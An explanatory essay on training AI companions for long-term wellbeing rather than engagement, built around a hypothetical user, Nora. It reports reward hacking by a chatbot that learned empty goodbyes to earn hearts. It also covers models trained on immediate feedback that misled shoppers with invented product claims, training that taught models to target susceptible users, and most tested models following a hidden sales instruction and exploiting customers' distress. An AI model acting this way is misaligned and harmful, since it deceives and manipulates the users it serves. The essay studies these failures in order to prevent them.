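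The quality of a surrogate depends on the outcome and the signals. Pinterest's version, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), approximates a user's long-term value from near-term behaviour. One part adds up everything the user does later in the session, with a discount:

session reward = γ × (value of the next action) + γ² × (value of the one after) + …

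Other parts reward return visits and interest in new kinds of content, and penalise reactions that tend to come before poor long-term outcomes.

The session reward would be a bad choice for a companion because it favors replies that prolong the conversation. If each further message counts as 1 and γ is 0.9, a teasing reply that keeps Nora for ten more messages earns about 5.9, while a closing reply followed by two messages earns about 1.7. Better early signals would be Nora's answer on Wednesday, whether she kept to her limit, and whether she rang her sister that week. The developer could use these to predict whether she will think the habit worthwhile in three months.

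A surrogate stays accurate for a new version of the companion only if that version affects the slow outcome through the early signals, and in the same way as before. Suppose an update makes Nora feel slightly guilty whenever she leaves. Her Wednesday answers might stay the same even though she resents the app three months later. The surrogate would miss this harm because its inputs had not changed.

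### How training breaks a good prediction

Meta has published an unusually detailed example of a surrogate that worked well until a model was trained to maximize it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a quick signal of user satisfaction for the Meta AI chatbot, and chose the heart that users can attach to a reply. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings.

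Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then checked it against ten past versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version produced in live tests.

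Han and colleagues next used the model in a weighted reward. They kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and varied the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often and to ask about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day. At the highest weight, it sometimes kept saying goodbye, turn after turn, when the user's message was unclear.

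The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so this kind of reward will probably affect companion products most.

The correlation of 0.95 correctly described chatbots that had not been trained on the prediction. With those chatbots, a farewell usually meant that the conversation had gone well, but training produced farewells without the good conversation. A predictor of later approval could fail in the same way. If Nora tends to give an evening a good rating the next day when she has talked about her sister, the companion may start mentioning her sister in every reply, even when Nora wants help with a recipe.

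*Machine Love* (2023) shows a similar failure in a simulation. An agent with a need for belonging moves around a grid whose cells differ in how strongly they attract it and how well they meet the need. An optimisation process redesigns the grid over many generations. When the grid was optimised for the agent's flourishing, engagement also rose. When it was optimised for engagement, both rose at first, but later the process produced cells that attracted the agent strongly and hardly met its need. The simulation assumes that a cell can attract the agent without benefiting it, so it can't show how often this happens with real companions. But it does show why a developer can't rely on an encouraging result from the first few rounds of training.

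It helps to collect delayed ratings of the new companion after each round and retrain the predictor on them, so that empty farewells start to lower a reply's score. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model also slows the process. Han and colleagues relied mostly on trying several weights, and judged 0.1 a healthy balance.

### A limit on predicted regret

A weighted sum always lets enough delight tonight make up for regret next week. A developer who objects to that exchange can set a limit instead. Training then maximises the immediate score, and predicted regret must not exceed a ceiling c. A common method subtracts a penalty:

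immediate score − λ × (predicted regret − c)

The algorithm raises λ while regret is above the ceiling and lowers it, to no less than zero, when regret is below.

Suppose the teasing reply has a 40% chance of regret, the closing reply has a 10% chance, and the ceiling is 20%. If the ceiling applies to every reply, the companion can't tease at 11:40, however much Nora would enjoy it. If it applies to the average, the companion can tease on one such night in three, because a third of 40% plus two thirds of 10% is 20%. With the penalty, the two replies score the same when λ = 1, since 0.9 − 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.1 are both 0.5.

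Han and colleagues suggest fixing the farewells with a limit of this kind. Hearts would count only for replies that also scored high on helpfulness, so a goodbye would be allowed at the natural end of a chat but not in the middle.

An average regret rate can hide harm concentrated in a few users. If 90% of users regret 5% of their evenings and the other 10% regret 55% of them, the average is 10%, well below a ceiling of 20%. The developer should therefore apply the ceiling to each user, or at least to groups such as the heaviest users. The ceiling also depends on how well the model predicts regret. If users regret 15% of evenings overall and the model can barely tell one evening from another, nearly all its predictions will be close to 15%, and the ceiling will rarely take effect. A limit also does nothing to encourage good evenings, since it treats a reply with a 1% chance of regret the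 same as one with 19%.

### Foresight and hindsight

Both designs so far depend on predicting Nora's later judgement from data about past conversations. Hindsight feedback instead changes what the evaluator knows when she judges. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that advice is only as good as its consequences. People who rate advice straight away have to guess those consequences, and the adviser can influence their guess.

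A finished conversation is given two values. One is U(s), how well things will turn out for the user if the true situation is s.

foresight value = the average of U(s), weighted by how likely the user thinks each s is

hindsight value = the average of U(s), weighted by how likely a separate world model thinks each s is

A world model predicts what will happen. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot's exaggeration leaves her 95% sure that a television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the world model estimates the chance at 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Exaggeration raises the customer's confidence, but it can't raise the world model's estimate as long as the developer keeps the chatbot's claims out of the world model's input. Even an inaccurate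 world model therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead.

The training procedure therefore has an evaluator see a simulated result before giving a judgement. The chatbot advises a user, the user decides what to do, and the world model simulates the result for the evaluator. The developer then trains the chatbot on these judgements with the usual RLHF algorithms. Liang and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

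### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each scenario, the user had three options and one firm requirement. The chatbot could see a table of prices and eight features per option, but the user had to ask about the features. A larger language model played the user, the world model and the evaluator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

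The researchers could calculate the user's true utility exactly. It was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her choice lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so buying the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell in the shopping, restaurant and course tasks. In the shopping task, one model ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to tell customers what they hoped to hear. In one conversation, a model trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table did not specify that television's resolution.

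When the evaluator learned before judging whether the purchase met the requirement, true utility rose to 0.18. Satisfaction at the end was 0.41, far below the misleading model's 0.97. The method also worked when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, giving a true utility of 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained models on 200 people, who made an imaginary purchase in one of ten scenarios. They rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

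| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown no difference between one that misled its customers and one that mostly helped them. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that the timing of feedback can change what a model learns, and that people notice the result.

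The method failed where the evaluator's hindsight was incomplete. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot told her that only a $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model and it met her requirement, so an evaluator who saw only that outcome had no reason to complain. But her true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, out of a possible 1. When Liang and colleagues gave the evaluator full information about every option, satisfaction and utility aligned in the shopping task.

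### From purchases to friendship

The smaller world model did well in the shopping task partly because the outcome could be checked against facts. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the customer knew what she needed before she spoke to the chatbot. There is no such table of facts for Nora's sister. If the companion drafts a message to her and the developer wants to show an evaluator what happens next, the world model has to invent the sister's reply from Nora's account alone, and Nora wrongly believes that her sister is angry. The shopping result is therefore little evidence of how well a world model can simulate a family.

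Hindsight simulation also relies on separating the conversation from its consequences. A chatbot's words affect which television the customer buys, but not whether the television works. A companion's words also affect the user directly. An hour of reassurance may change Nora's mood, her confidence on the phone and how much she wants to make the call. The simulation omits these effects if the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's input, but including it lets the companion's account of the sister distort the predicted outcome, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

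The horizon is longer too. Liang and colleagues prove that showing an evaluator N further steps of consequences leaves an error of at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each day with a companion is worth between 0 and 1 to Nora, and she discounts by 1% a day (γ = 0.99), so all her future days are worth at most 100. The possible error is still about 92 after a week of hindsight, and about 2.5 after a year. These are worst cases, and most weeks give some indication of how later ones will go. Still, the guarantee that suits a purchase is too weak to be much use for a relationship unless the simulation runs for months, and nobody has shown that a current model can predict a person's life over that long.

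The dishwasher example has a parallel here too. An evaluator who sees that Nora had a pleasant month won't see the friend she would have met if she had gone out on Thursdays. Nora also can't return the month, so the developer has no simple test of regret like the one in the human study.

Hindsight simulation is therefore most promising for the parts of companionship that resemble purchases, with a definite moment of choice and fairly quick results. Examples are a message to a relative, a yearly subscription or a decision to skip work tomorrow. If Nora is writing to her sister, the developer could simulate a warm reply, a cold one and silence, and ask evaluators to judge the draft after seeing all three. They would rate a draft that reads well only if the sister responds warmly below one that holds up in every case. Real outcomes are better than simulated ones. When Nora reports what her sister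 wrote back, the developer can use Nora's judgement directly and check the simulations against it.

### Rewarding a whole week

Some of a companion's effects appear only through repetition, so judging single replies would miss them. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) simulates a user whose loneliness drifts over time. Comfort gives the user relief, but repeated short-term comfort also adds to a running total of harm. The paper compares agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing, and finds that optimising engagement led to policies that favoured immediate relief without reducing the underlying loneliness.

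A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the reward period matters. Suppose comforting Nora lowers her loneliness by 2 points tonight but raises it by 0.1 on every later night. A companion rewarded for one night would always comfort her. If the reward covers thirty nights, comfort on the first night lowers her loneliness by 2 points but adds 2.9 over the remaining nights, so the companion would hold back. From the eleventh night onwards it would comfort her every time, because fewer than twenty nights remain for the increases to add up. Near the end of a fixed period, most of the later harm isn't counted, so the developer should use overlapping periods or add a prediction of what happens afterwards.

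The simulation is built on the assumption that repeated comfort harms users, so it shows what engagement training would do if comfort were harmful in this way. Comfort may not harm some users like this, and a companion trained on the simulation would needlessly withhold it from them.

A user's one answer about a week covers hundreds of replies, so in practice it is again hard to tell which replies to reward. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes three kinds of signal that a developer could use, each costing more than the last.

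The easiest signal to collect is a marker that psychologists have linked to wellbeing and that a model can score on each reply. For example, the model could score whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to see someone else's point of view, or offers support without endorsing her account. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would first have to check these markers against outcomes that matter. Otherwise the companion might learn to ask "How do you think she felt?" mechanically, as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

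With moderate resources, the developer can use a value model to estimate, during a conversation, how it will turn out, and reward each step by how much the estimate improves. Suppose the estimate of Nora's approval on Wednesday starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 when the companion brings up her sister, and reaches 0.75 when they fix a time for the call. On Wednesday she gives the evening 0.8. The steps earn 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to the final 0.8 minus the starting 0.5. The starting estimate doesn't depend on what the companion does, so this method, called potential-based shaping, gives feedback along the way without changing which evening scores best. The developer still has to decide what the final score should measure.

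The hardest signal to collect is a direct comparison of whole conversations or longer periods. The developer can use the Bradley–Terry formula from ordinary RLHF to compare two evenings or two weeks instead of two replies. The developer doesn't have to guess which reply mattered, but has to wait for an outcome for every training example. Nora also lives each week only once, so the developer has to compare her week with another user's, or with a different week of her own in which other things had changed.

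Anderson and colleagues illustrate the need for these signals with a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, so no rating of a single turn would penalise it, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation.

### A mode that users choose

The main proposal in the same paper is that every provider of large language models should offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and could choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would give a brief reason tied to the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

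Anderson and colleagues aim at wellbeing, which can differ from reflective preference, as Nora's difficult phone calls show. But several of the outcomes they want to reward, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, are close to what she would endorse. They also want limits that protect other people. Without those limits, a companion rewarded only for Nora's approval would score well even if it turned her against her sister, as long as she remained pleased.

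They answer four objections. The first is that ordinary preference training is the best default. They reply that it can remain the default, since the new mode is an addition. The second is that long-term outcomes are noisy and private. They reply that companies already optimise engagement and retention, which also shape users' lives and which nobody audits, and they propose that users volunteer a minimum of follow-up data. The third is that the approach is paternalistic. They reply that users would have a choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule, but concede that labels and defaults would still steer people. The fourth is that product features such as reminders would be enough. They reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such features. The GPT-4o update supports this reply, since its training reward outweighed a written rule against flattery.

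An opt-in mode may not reach the people who need it most. Few users change settings, and someone who comes to a companion at midnight for reassurance is unlikely to ask for a coach. A developer could offer the choice during the first calm check-in, when Nora sets her limit. The paper argues for building such a mode but reports no trained model, so it offers no evidence yet on how well one would work.

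### Whether retention could do the job

A company would need none of this if it could reward its companion for keeping users over many months. It already has the data, and the reward would be good for its finances.

One argument for retention is that companies whose companions really helped people would win users from those whose companions were merely hard to stop using. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there, but Nora's friends needn't use her companion, so she can leave it more easily if it is bad for her. People also often know when a habit is harming them, and they can talk about it with a supportive companion. Computer games designed to be compulsive face similar competition from many that aren't.

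Experience with feeds gives this some support. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube reduced its recommendations of tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A company that looked only at the first month would have made the wrong choice in both cases, even if it cared only about engagement. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, suggesting a pause is sometimes the best way to maximise long-term engagement.

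But people return for years to things they no longer like. They complain about social networks and keep using them, and they buy lottery tickets knowing the odds. Companion users may be lonelier than average and find it harder to leave. Switching is also harder than the competition argument assumes, because a new companion would not remember the story about the sister. Flattery may also persuade users that a harmful companion is good for them, so they would see no reason to look for another.

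The evidence on companions points more in this direction but is weaker than the evidence on feeds. In the four-week trial of warm and cool models, 23% of participants came to like their model less while wanting it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that those who used companions more intensively, confided in them more or used them for companionship saw other people less in person. Seeing people less was associated with lower wellbeing later. The indirect association between use and wellbeing was only −0.02 for each kind of use, and the study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so something else may explain these associations. But if companions do displace human company even slightly, a retention reward would count a user's growing reliance on a companion as success.

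Agarwal and colleagues' model treats lasting return visits as evidence of usefulness. They acknowledge that even within their own theory, simply maximising the number of daily users can go wrong. A platform could maximise that number by leaving users wanting so much more after every session that the short-term pull never had time to fade.

Retention doesn't measure whether users endorse their use of a companion or why they leave. In a hypothetical example, two versions of a companion each start with 1,000 users. After three months, version A still has 600 users, 540 of whom endorse their use on reflection. Version B has 700, of whom 500 do. Retention favours B, although more users endorse their use of A. Retention also counts all 400 users who left A as losses, even though some may have left because they had made friends or repaired a quarrel.

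Retention is also hard to train on. Han and colleagues warn that such slow signals can be much harder to predict than hearts. Participants in Cunningham's workshop had found no agreed way to identify which rewards maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and long, and ordinary records mix the product's effect with differences between its users.

The feed experiments suggest that long-term retention is a better target than a month's activity, and a sudden fall in retention is a good reason to investigate. If retention is the main reward for a companion, the developer should combine it with the user's own judgement. If Nora makes up with her sister and starts opening the app twice a week instead of every night, the developer should ask her whether she is glad about the change and score the companion on her answer.

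## When the companion changes the preferences it serves

If a developer scores the companion on whether Nora is glad about how she now spends her evenings, the companion can score well either by helping her spend them as she wants or by changing what she wants until she is glad anyway. The second is preference influence, in which the system serving a user changes what she wants. Delayed ratings don't prevent it. Waiting a month before asking Nora lets her midnight mood pass, but also gives the companion a month to change the standards she will judge by.

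A companion can change its users' preferences without anyone planning it. If users who grow tired of their friends then rate the companion higher, training will favour the replies that made them tire of their friends. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the way a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences over a long period of use.

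### Evidence that talking to an AI changes preferences

The most direct evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one of the two for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

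Shi and colleagues also analysed the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people discussed a randomly assigned type of topic. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI (before, after) | Would choose a human (before, after) |
|---|---|---|
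| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The non-personal group shows roughly how a month of using ChatGPT changes preferences without personal conversations. Subtracting that group's changes leaves a 12.8-point rise in choosing an AI and an 8.8-point fall in choosing a human among people who discussed personal topics. These are stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom the participants turned to afterwards. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models similarly increased people's interest in future AI companionship.

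### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the usual assumption that a person's wants stay fixed. At each step of their model, the world is in some situation s and the user is in some cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and both the next situation and her next cognitive state can depend on it:

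P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Let R(θ, t) be the value that someone in state θ places on what happens at step t. With fixed preferences there is only one θ, and the best course of action has the highest total value. If the system can change θ, the same evening has a different value for each state Nora could be in, and the developer has to choose which state's values to count.

| Whose preferences count | What the system maximises |
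|---|---|
| Initial | The sum of R(θ₀, t), using her state at the start |
| Current | The sum of R(θₜ, t), using her state at each step |
| Final | The sum of R(θ_H, t), using her state at the end |
| Uninfluenced | The sum of R(θ, t), averaged over the states she would probably have been in at step t if the system had done nothing |

Carroll and colleagues point out that developers already make this choice, usually without noticing. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. Asking Nora about a whole month is closer still to using final preferences.

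### A year of evenings

Suppose Nora has one free evening a week. She rates an evening with friends at 7 and an evening with the companion at 4. Under one policy (a rule for how the companion acts), the companion supports her friendships, she spends all 52 evenings with friends, and her preferences stay the same. Under another, she spends them all with the companion, which changes her preferences. Her rating of those evenings rises by half a point a week until it reaches 9 in the eleventh week and stays there. She would still rate an evening with friends at 7.

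| Whose preferences count | Supporting her friendships | Shifting her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 364 | 208 |
| Current | 364 | 440.5 |
| Final | 364 | 468 |
| Uninfluenced, if she would not have changed | 364 | 208 |

If each policy is judged by the preferences Nora ends up with, the policy that shifted her scores higher. This comparison assumes that a 9 from the later Nora means as much as a 9 from the earlier one would have, but the problem remains without that assumption. The Nora who kept her friends prefers her own year by 364 to 208, and the Nora who changed prefers hers by 468 to 364, so a developer who surveyed either of them would find a satisfied user.

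Using current preferences only delays the problem. Over 13 weeks or fewer, supporting her friendships has the higher total, because the early evenings with the companion are worth less to her. Over 14 weeks or more, shifting her preferences has the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where preferences can change only once, permanently. If the change leads to a higher average reward than the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

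Rewarding a companion over weeks instead of single replies reveals slow harms, but it also lets the companion earn more reward by slowly changing the user's preferences. Shortening the period doesn't fully solve this problem. Clickbait changes how users feel about a site within a single step, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust.

### Changes that users would welcome

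Judging by initial preferences protects Nora's friendships, but it would also prevent changes she would be glad of. Suppose the alternative to seeing friends is singing in a choir. She is shy and rates a choir evening at 4, but with encouragement her rating would rise to 9 over ten weeks. The totals are the same as before, so by her initial preferences seeing friends again scores 364 and the choir 208, and the companion never encourages her to sing.

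Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with identical mathematics. In one, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see until he becomes a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she wants more nudges. In each case, the first intervention is worth −100 to the person beforehand, and later ones are worth 100 to the person afterwards. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore can't be used to justify the nudges while ruling out the conspiracy theories.

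Serving a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Uninfluenced preferences, those a user would have without the companion, allow for some growth. If a friend would have taken Nora to the choir anyway, the companion can take her growing love of singing into account. But if she would have gone only with the companion's encouragement, the companion has to act as if she had never learned to enjoy singing. This standard doesn't help Derek either, since he would want to be a poet with or without the companion. The developer also can't observe the life Nora would have had without the companion.

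Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, under which the system may act only in ways that every version of the user it could bring about considers at least as good as doing nothing. Suppose Nora would spend 26 evenings with friends and 26 with the companion if it did nothing. That year is worth 286 by her initial preferences and 416 by her shifted ones. Supporting her friendships raises the value to 364 by her initial preferences but lowers it to 364 by her shifted ones, so the shifted Nora would object, even though she doesn't exist yet. Shifting her preferences lowers the value to 208 by her initial ones, so the initial Nora would object. In this example, every change in how she divides her evenings fails the test, so the companion does nothing.

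### From simulated users to hidden sales goals

Training can also teach a model to target the users who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to treat susceptible users differently, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and the remedies the researchers tried were only partly effective.

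The 2024 study used only simulated users, and later work found that these can behave differently from real ones. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users were more sycophantic than human users and sought a relationship more strongly. They were also more sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas in human conversations the models were more sycophantic than the users. The 2024 result therefore shows what training can exploit if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

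Recent models can exploit a user's vulnerability without any such training when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, such as a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. They recorded which option each model recommended, then added a hidden instruction from the business to promote the other one. Fourteen models followed the instruction, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to support it.

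Given a plain instruction to promote an option, nine open models exploited what customers disclosed 6.7 percentage points more often when the customers were anxious than when they were calm. The difference between customers who were short of money and those who weren't was 10.4 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, which is mildly reassuring for lonely users, although the scenarios involved everyday decisions rather than companionship. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a developer can largely prevent this behaviour.

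The cause here was a business's instruction, so the study doesn't confirm that training on real feedback produces targeting. But a companion's operator could write such an instruction too, for example to sell a subscription, and users might not complain. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that people chose the worse option by five to eight, yet people rated the advisers as helpful.

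### Comparing users with different exposure

To find out whether the companion changed Nora's preferences, a developer needs to estimate how they would have changed without it. Users with less exposure can provide that estimate if exposure is assigned at random. Otherwise, people who were already losing touch with their friends may choose to use the companion more. The non-personal group in Shi and colleagues' analysis was assigned at random, but the one-session group in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was not.

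Even a randomised comparison can only show the developer that the companion influences its users, not whether it influenced a particular user such as Nora. A net rise of 12.8 points could mean that about one person in eight switched to choosing an AI, or that more people did while others switched away from one.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

A developer could also restrict the influence directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose measuring the gap between a user's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline, then setting two limits:

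gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step t

In Nora's year with the companion, the gap in how she rates those evenings grows from 0 to 5 points by the eleventh week and stays there, so the weekly gaps add up to 232.5. With δ set at 2, the shift would have to stop in the fifth week, when she rates an evening with the companion at 6 and still prefers her friends. The formula uses δ to limit the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A speed limit of half a point a week would have allowed the whole shift.

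These limits would stop Nora's love of singing from growing past the same point. The developer could instead penalise only the shifts that nothing in her life explains, by subtracting a multiple of the unexplained gap from the companion's reward. If she enjoys the choir more because she has learned to read music, the developer has an explanation that doesn't depend on what the companion says. If she sees her friends less because "they never really cared", the developer should check whether she or the companion said so first. But if explanations reduce the penalty, training will favour replies that supply them, so the companion's account of a shift shouldn't count.

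The baseline is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect harm such as addiction. If a user drank every night before she installed the companion, staying close to that baseline would mean continuing to drink.

The framework requires users to endorse the outcome at the end, but a companion could meet this requirement by changing their preferences. The framework also forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind a user's preferences, which gives firmer protection where someone can check the facts. If the companion strengthens Nora's false belief that her sister is angry, it breaks this rule even if Nora is pleased with the conversation.

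### Judgements from before heavy use

The developer can ask Nora what she wants before the companion has had much chance to influence her. If the developer asks only how much she values each kind of evening, her answers will count against the choir as much as against losing her friends. A better question is which changes in herself she would welcome. She might say that she would love to become less shy and would be alarmed to find herself avoiding her friends. Carroll and colleagues note that their model does not explicitly represent preferences about influence itself, and suggest adding them.

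The developer has to ask Nora for her preferences very early, since five minutes of conversation changed people's stated choices in experiments by Shi and colleagues. For people who already use a companion heavily, it is too late. Nora also can't anticipate every change worth having, and treating her first answers as binding would bring back the problem with initial preferences. The developer should instead use those answers to decide when to ask again. If she starts turning down invitations, the developer can show her what she wrote in the first week and ask whether she still agrees, preferably after she has used the companion less for a week or two.

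### Making influence visible

Users may resist influence better if they can see it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from her, and studies an interface that exposes the tactics during a conversation. For a companion, the most useful disclosures might be simple ones, such as that the company earns more when users stay longer or that the companion has been instructed to promote a subscription.

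Outside auditors can also look for hidden goals. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, while general-purpose models asked to judge the replies averaged at most 62%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. They would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 replies were exploitative and a detector correctly classified 79% of both the exploitative and the harmless replies, it would flag 79 exploitative replies and 2,079 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

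A detector may find nothing when preferences shift slowly, because each reply that makes an evening with the companion slightly more appealing can be harmless on its own. Telling users that they are talking to an AI does not necessarily prevent influence either. Participants in the experiments by Shi and colleagues knew whether they were talking to an AI, and their choices still changed.

### Influence, learning, therapy and friendship

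Friends change each other's tastes all the time, and therapists and teachers do so deliberately, so a change in Nora's preferences does not prove that the companion wronged her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, suggests that a robot may influence a person if it helps her pursue her own aims, does so openly and lets her say no once she understands what it is doing. Manipulation replaces her reflective interests with the aims of the system or its designer.

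Therapy usually meets these conditions, since the client brings a problem and agrees to work on it. If Nora asks the companion to help her feel less afraid of phone calls, and she later needs less help with them, the change resembles successful therapy. Friendship is harder to use as a standard. Friends rarely announce that they are influencing someone, and a jealous friend may talk Nora out of seeing other people, as the companion does in the shifting policy. But unlike the companion, a friend has needs that Nora must sometimes put first, and doesn't learn what to say from the reactions of millions of people.

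Shi and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to separate learning from other influence. Participants who had wanted a human but talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Their ratings rose to match what people who chose the AI had expected, so they seem to have learned that their forecast was wrong. Participants also became less likely to choose humans over the month, which is harder to explain as learning because talking to ChatGPT teaches people little about their friends. They answered separate questions about choosing an AI and choosing a human, so choosing an AI didn't require them to give up choosing a human.

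People whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about twice the odds of choosing an AI. The validation may not have caused this preference, because people who were already starting to like the AI may have confided in it more and so received more validation.

The developer can check whether Nora's new preference depends on anything false, whether she keeps it after learning how it developed, and whether it lasts through a period of lighter use. But her preference could pass all three tests because her friends have stopped inviting her out. She would then have good reason to prefer the companion, since the alternative is an evening alone, and no check on her preferences would detect what she has lost. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should preserve a person's future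 options when it is uncertain what she wants, and Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI offering emotional support should also encourage users to contact people. Helping Nora answer her friends' invitations in the early weeks would preserve her option to spend evenings with them as well as with the companion while her preferences are still changing.

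## What the companion should do when the two preferences conflict

Nora's limit is now half past eleven. The following Tuesday, the companion winds down at that time, as she asked. At midnight she opens the app again and writes that she can't sleep and wants to talk. Her plan and her present wish conflict, and the companion has to reply within seconds, long before she can say what she thinks of the evening in hindsight.

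### Six possible responses

| Response | What happens at midnight | Whose decision it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The conversation carries on as if she had set no limit | Nora's at midnight |
| Remind | The companion mentions her limit once, then does what she wants | Nora's at midnight, with the plan in mind |
| Ask | The companion asks whether tonight is different from what she expected on Sunday | Nora's at midnight, after she has thought of a reason |
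| Delay | She waits ten minutes and can then continue | Nora's at midnight, if the wish lasts |
| Close | The app ends the conversation until morning | Nora's on Sunday |
| Refuse | The app stays open, but the companion turns down what she asks for | The developer's, unless Nora arranged it in advance |

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists designers' serving only what a user wants right now as a possible cause of harm, even though complying looks like respect for the user. Its example is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to stop smoking.

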